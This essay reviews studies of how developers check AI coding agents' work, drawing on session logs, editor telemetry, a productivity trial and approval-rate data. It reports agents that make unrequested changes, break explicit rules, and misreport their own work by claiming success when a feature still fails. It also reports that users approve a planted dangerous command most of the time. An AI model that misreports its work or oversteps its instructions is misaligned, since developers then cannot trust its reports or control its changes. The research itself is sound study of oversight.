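Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in the editor Cursor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers worked wherever they normally did, so this was a field experiment, but the recordings contain the same kind of evidence as the laboratory studies.

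Annotators labelled the screen recordings in roughly ten-second steps. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks that allowed AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. All usable recordings, with and without AI, averaged 68 minutes, so 9% is about six minutes per task.

Those six minutes include both editing and reading. They leave out running tests, and probably also some later reading of generated code, because reading existing code had its own label. The annotators also started with shorter recordings, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a colleague's review. The total share of time spent checking AI-generated code was therefore probably higher than 9%.

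Becker and colleagues report that the 13 developers whose usage data they could collect accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. Cursor's records counted suggested and accepted lines, so the figure may be a share of lines rather than of changes. In that case, one rejected 500-line change would outweigh dozens of small accepted ones.

The low acceptance rate fits the high standards of these projects. In a survey, 75% of the developers said they read every line of the AI-generated code they used, and 56% said they usually made major changes to it. But the developers also thought AI had made them 20% faster, when tasks that allowed AI had taken 19% longer. They may have misjudged how much they read as well.

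Part of reviewing was looking for changes nobody had requested. One developer said the AI had made "weird changes in other parts of the code" that took time to find and remove. Knowing the project presumably helped. The students building zic-zac-zoe and the professionals working on the golf application would have had more trouble recognising a change that didn't belong.

These shares are also dated, because most of the work took place in February and March 2025, when agents typically handled shorter jobs. The 4% spent waiting is much less than the 19% that Qiao and colleagues' developers spent watching their agent a year later, although the two categories don't match exactly. METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025, but it reports in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the data are an unreliable guide to the tools' current effect on productivity.

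### The missing gaze study

As of early December 2026, no published, completed study appears to have tracked developers' eyes while they reviewed a working agent's edits. The closest is the labelling experiment by Khojah and colleagues, but their participants read human-written code in files that no agent was changing.

Tools for such a study are starting to appear. Albarazi and colleagues built a browser viewer for GazeAide that displays past sessions with the coding agent Codex, including the diffs, and lets developers mark passages as reviewed. So far, the researchers have demonstrated the system only with invented content and a mouse pointer in place of gaze.

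Gaze data would help most where existing records are ambiguous. Suppose a developer opens a diff of three files and clicks "Accept All" after 40 seconds. An eye tracker might show 35 seconds on the first file and none on the third. If researchers had planted an unrequested change in the third file, they could tell whether a developer never saw it or looked at it and thought it was fine. A developer who never saw it might need an interface that draws attention to unexpected files, while one who looked and accepted it might need a better explanation of what the change does.

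## Checking in logs of everyday work with AI tools

Large collections of session logs show that developers often discard or correct what coding agents produce, but they show much less about whether anyone read the code that was kept. A log typically contains the developer's messages, the agent's replies and actions, and sometimes the code that the developer finally committed (saved to the project's history). A developer who reads a diff for ten minutes and finds nothing wrong may therefore leave no trace in the log.

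### What survives into a commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who use Entire, a tool that records work with coding agents and links it to commits. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions. By September there were almost 18,000, from more than 700 public projects, with 2 million agent actions such as reading a file or running a command. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

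The researchers traced what happened to the agent's code by replaying its file edits in order, tagging every line it had added, and comparing the result with the commit. They could match lines to commits unambiguously in just under half of the sessions. The table excludes sessions in which people wrote all the committed code.

| What happened to the agent's lines | All | Agent wrote less than 99% of the commit | Agent wrote 99% or more |
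|---|---|---|---|
| They survived into the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| The agent overwrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| The developer overwrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| The developer deleted them or left them out | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

The third row is 100% minus the other three. Developers dropped about eleven times as many of the agent's lines as they overwrote, and they can drop a whole file without reading it. However, they can also ask the agent to make a change, which then counts as the agent's own rewriting.

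A dropped line, like a deleted completion, doesn't necessarily mean that the developer found a fault. The line may have been part of a temporary script that nobody meant to commit, or the agent may have removed it. Agents often delete files with shell commands, and the description of the replay mentions only editing tools, so the replay may miss those deletions. The lines had rarely just moved elsewhere, though. Of 100 deletions the researchers checked by hand, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

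Code survival is also hard to interpret. More code survived when the agent wrote nearly everything, which Baumann and colleagues acknowledge could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. A security scanner found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 added lines in these agent-written commits, compared with 0.15 when developers and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Some of those problems probably got through because nobody checked the code. But a third of all findings concerned one common shortcut in automation scripts, which a developer could read and knowingly accept.

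The first release of the data had a survival rate of only 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the sample also changed. The number of projects more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. The survival rate would probably also have risen if developers had started reading less of the code.

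The recorded times don't settle the question. Baumann and colleagues exclude any pause of more than two minutes from session time, so someone who spends five minutes reading a diff in another window counts as idle.

### When developers object

Complaints are better evidence of checking than deletions, because developers often explain what is wrong. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify messages as corrections, rejections, reports of failure or other. In Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

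Not all of this pushback means someone caught a mistake, because the model's instructions were to count changes of direction as corrections, including "on second thought, skip the tests". The model was also fairly unreliable, agreeing with human judges about whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter definition to 20,574 sessions. They looked for episodes in which a developer's objection showed that the agent had departed from an instruction or intention. They used a language model to identify 29,896 candidate episodes, then ran a second pass to discard those the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and confirmed 93%.

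By this definition, there were about 5 episodes per 100 developer messages in command-line sessions and 13 in editor sessions. The pushback rate in SWE-chat, which consists largely of command-line sessions, is about nine times the command-line figure. One episode can include several objections, which explains part of the difference, but the stricter definition probably matters more. Neither rate directly measures how many mistakes developers noticed.

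The researchers classified what went wrong and how it ended, but not how the developer found out. The types of mistake offer some clues:

- In 38% of episodes, the agent broke an explicit rule. Some of these violations are visible in the chat, as when an agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it not to.
- In 23%, the agent misreported its own work. Often it announced success and the developer replied that the feature still failed, which suggests that the developer had tried it.
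- In 18%, the agent wrote faulty code. Developers can find such faults by reading, but also by running the program.

An episode can belong to more than one type. Many of these objections probably came from watching the chat or using the program rather than from reading code closely.

Only 1,504 episodes (9.3%) had a visible resolution. In the rest, it is unclear from the conversation whether anyone solved the problem. Among the 1,504, the agent fixed the problem after an objection in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The last figure doesn't measure how often agents find their own mistakes, because an episode enters the data only if a developer objects, which leaves out any mistake the agent fixes before then.

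Tang and colleagues point out that developers who silently fix a line in the editor are also missing from the data. This makes it harder to compare tools. Faulty code accounted for 23% of episodes in editor sessions but 8% in command-line sessions. Command-line agents may write better code, or developers may see less of the code in a terminal and so notice fewer faults.

The same doubt applies to the significant fall in episodes per message between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents improved during this period, and command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, became more common. The drop in complaints is reassuring only if developers were still checking the agents' work as closely as before.

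### Asking the assistant to check

*Programming by Chat* classified all 74,998 messages that developers sent in 11,579 Cursor and Copilot sessions. The researchers read samples to develop a list of 20 purposes, then had GPT-5 mini label every message, using the previous exchange as context. A message could have several labels. On 400 messages labelled by people, the model scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels.

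| Purpose of the message | Share of messages | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Report a failure | 24.0% | An error log, or a table that doesn't update |
| Understand the project | 8.2% | How the system determines an icon's position |
| Have the assistant review code | 2.7% | Whether the current implementation is correct |
| Have the assistant inspect a run | 1.3% | Run a command and check the results |
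| Confirm that something worked | 2.7% | "works" |

The researchers conclude that developers are handing comprehension and validation to the AI system. Developers clearly do so sometimes, but they rarely ask it for validation. The two kinds of request together account for about 3,000 messages, or roughly one for every four sessions. Questions about the project are twice as common.

The logs also can't show that these requests replaced the developer's own reading. They don't consistently record whether a developer accepted or rejected a change, let alone which files were open. One developer asked whether setting `progress<=0.05` would have a particular effect. That developer had probably read at least part of the code and wanted to confirm an interpretation.

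Reports of failure are the clearest sign of checking in this dataset, and they are six times as common as requests for validation. Someone usually has to run the program and look at the result before a developer can paste an error log or describe a button that doesn't respond. That code therefore reached "tested" on the scale of inspection depth. In many cases it is doubtful that the developer also understood the code, because these messages rarely named a cause in it. Successful tests are harder to count, since a satisfied developer often just asks for the next feature.

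### Approving an action is not reading the code

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. This rate, like a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions, is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

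A test with planted commands is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

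Users seem to pay more attention to plans. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. In the SWE-chat logs, presenting a finished plan makes up 0.1% of all actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupts the agent. A plan is easier to judge than the code that follows because it is shorter and uses ordinary language. But users may also reject a plan just because they have had a better idea.

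Many users skip approval requests. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code by Anthropic researchers, found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They could be supervising it more closely, but they may also interrupt more because users who no longer get requests have fewer other ways to stop the agent. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individual and team subscriptions, so approval rates will probably be an even weaker measure of users' attention.

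None of these figures measures how carefully people read code. Suppose Greta approves 40 of an agent's requests in an afternoon, each within a second, and commits the result without opening a file. Henrik lets the agent run without asking for approval, then reads the entire diff in his browser before he merges it. The agent's log contains 40 human decisions for Greta and none for Henrik, but only Henrik has read the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that 61% of surveyed developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code also said they often approved some kinds of action without a close look.

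Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, in which each prompt led to an average of about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading all of that output at an ordinary pace for prose would take 8 to 12 minutes per prompt. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as what code to write. Developers can still check the agent's decisions, but the data don't show how often they did so or whether anyone used the code afterwards.

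### Two years of editor telemetry

Editor telemetry covers work outside the chat, but it also has gaps. JetBrains' *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) compares 400 developers who used the company's AI Assistant at least monthly from April to October 2024 with 400 who never used it. The logs run from October 2022 to October 2024 and contain about 152 million events. The table shows the average month-to-month change in the count of each event.

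| Event | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | almost +600 | +75 |
| Deletions and undos | about +100 | about +7 |
| Debugging sessions started | No significant change | Slight decrease |
| Pastes from outside the editor | Little change | Little change |
| Returns to the editor window | about +6 | about −7 |

People who type more also delete more, so the AI users' additional deletions weren't necessarily corrections to generated code. The non-users added about 9 deletions for every 100 extra characters they typed. At that rate, the AI users' extra typing would account for about 56 of their 100 additional deletions. Some of the other 44 may well have been corrections to generated code, but the log doesn't record who wrote the deleted text.

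The debugging figures are just as hard to interpret. AI users typed more and more code without starting the debugger more often. Their code may have contained fewer errors, they may have checked it less, or they may have pasted error messages into a chat instead. Developers can also test code by running it without the debugger, and the five measures don't include those runs.

When a developer returns to the editor, the log records that they had been in another window, but not whether they were reading documentation, reading a diff or answering email. Reading inside the editor isn't recorded either, because scrolling through a file triggers none of the five events. JetBrains presents the results as patterns, not as effects of AI. Developers who adopted the assistant may have differed from the others in many ways, and some "non-users" may have used ChatGPT or another company's tool.

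JetBrains also concludes that developers hardly notice how their behaviour changes. It bases this partly on a separate survey, in which half of the 62 respondents reported no change in how much they edited. But the telemetry was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare anyone's answers with that person's log. The data also end before coding agents became common.

### Who shares session logs

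The three large session studies have overlapping data sources, so similar findings in them are not independent confirmation. Of the 20,574 sessions in the analysis of agents' mistakes, 5,785 come from the first release of SWE-chat. The other 14,789 come from SpecStory, the chat-export tool that also supplied the data for *Programming by Chat*.

Both collections contain only sessions that developers published with their code. In the *Programming by Chat* sample, 67% of the projects had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 commits on four active days. Many were probably hobby projects or experiments, where a mistake does little harm and no colleague reviews the code. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from the project in which Entire develops its own tool.

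These samples could well understate how much checking happens in professional work. Most of the developers in METR's trial, who worked on established projects, said they read every line of the generated code they used. The samples could also overstate checking, because people who install a tool to document what their agents do may care more about oversight than most.

SWE-chat also misses some of the strictest reviews. A session enters the dataset only through a commit, so a developer who reads the agent's work, judges all of it useless and discards it may not appear in the data. Baumann and colleagues expect this to make agents look more successful than they are. It also leaves out cases in which a developer's checking worked.
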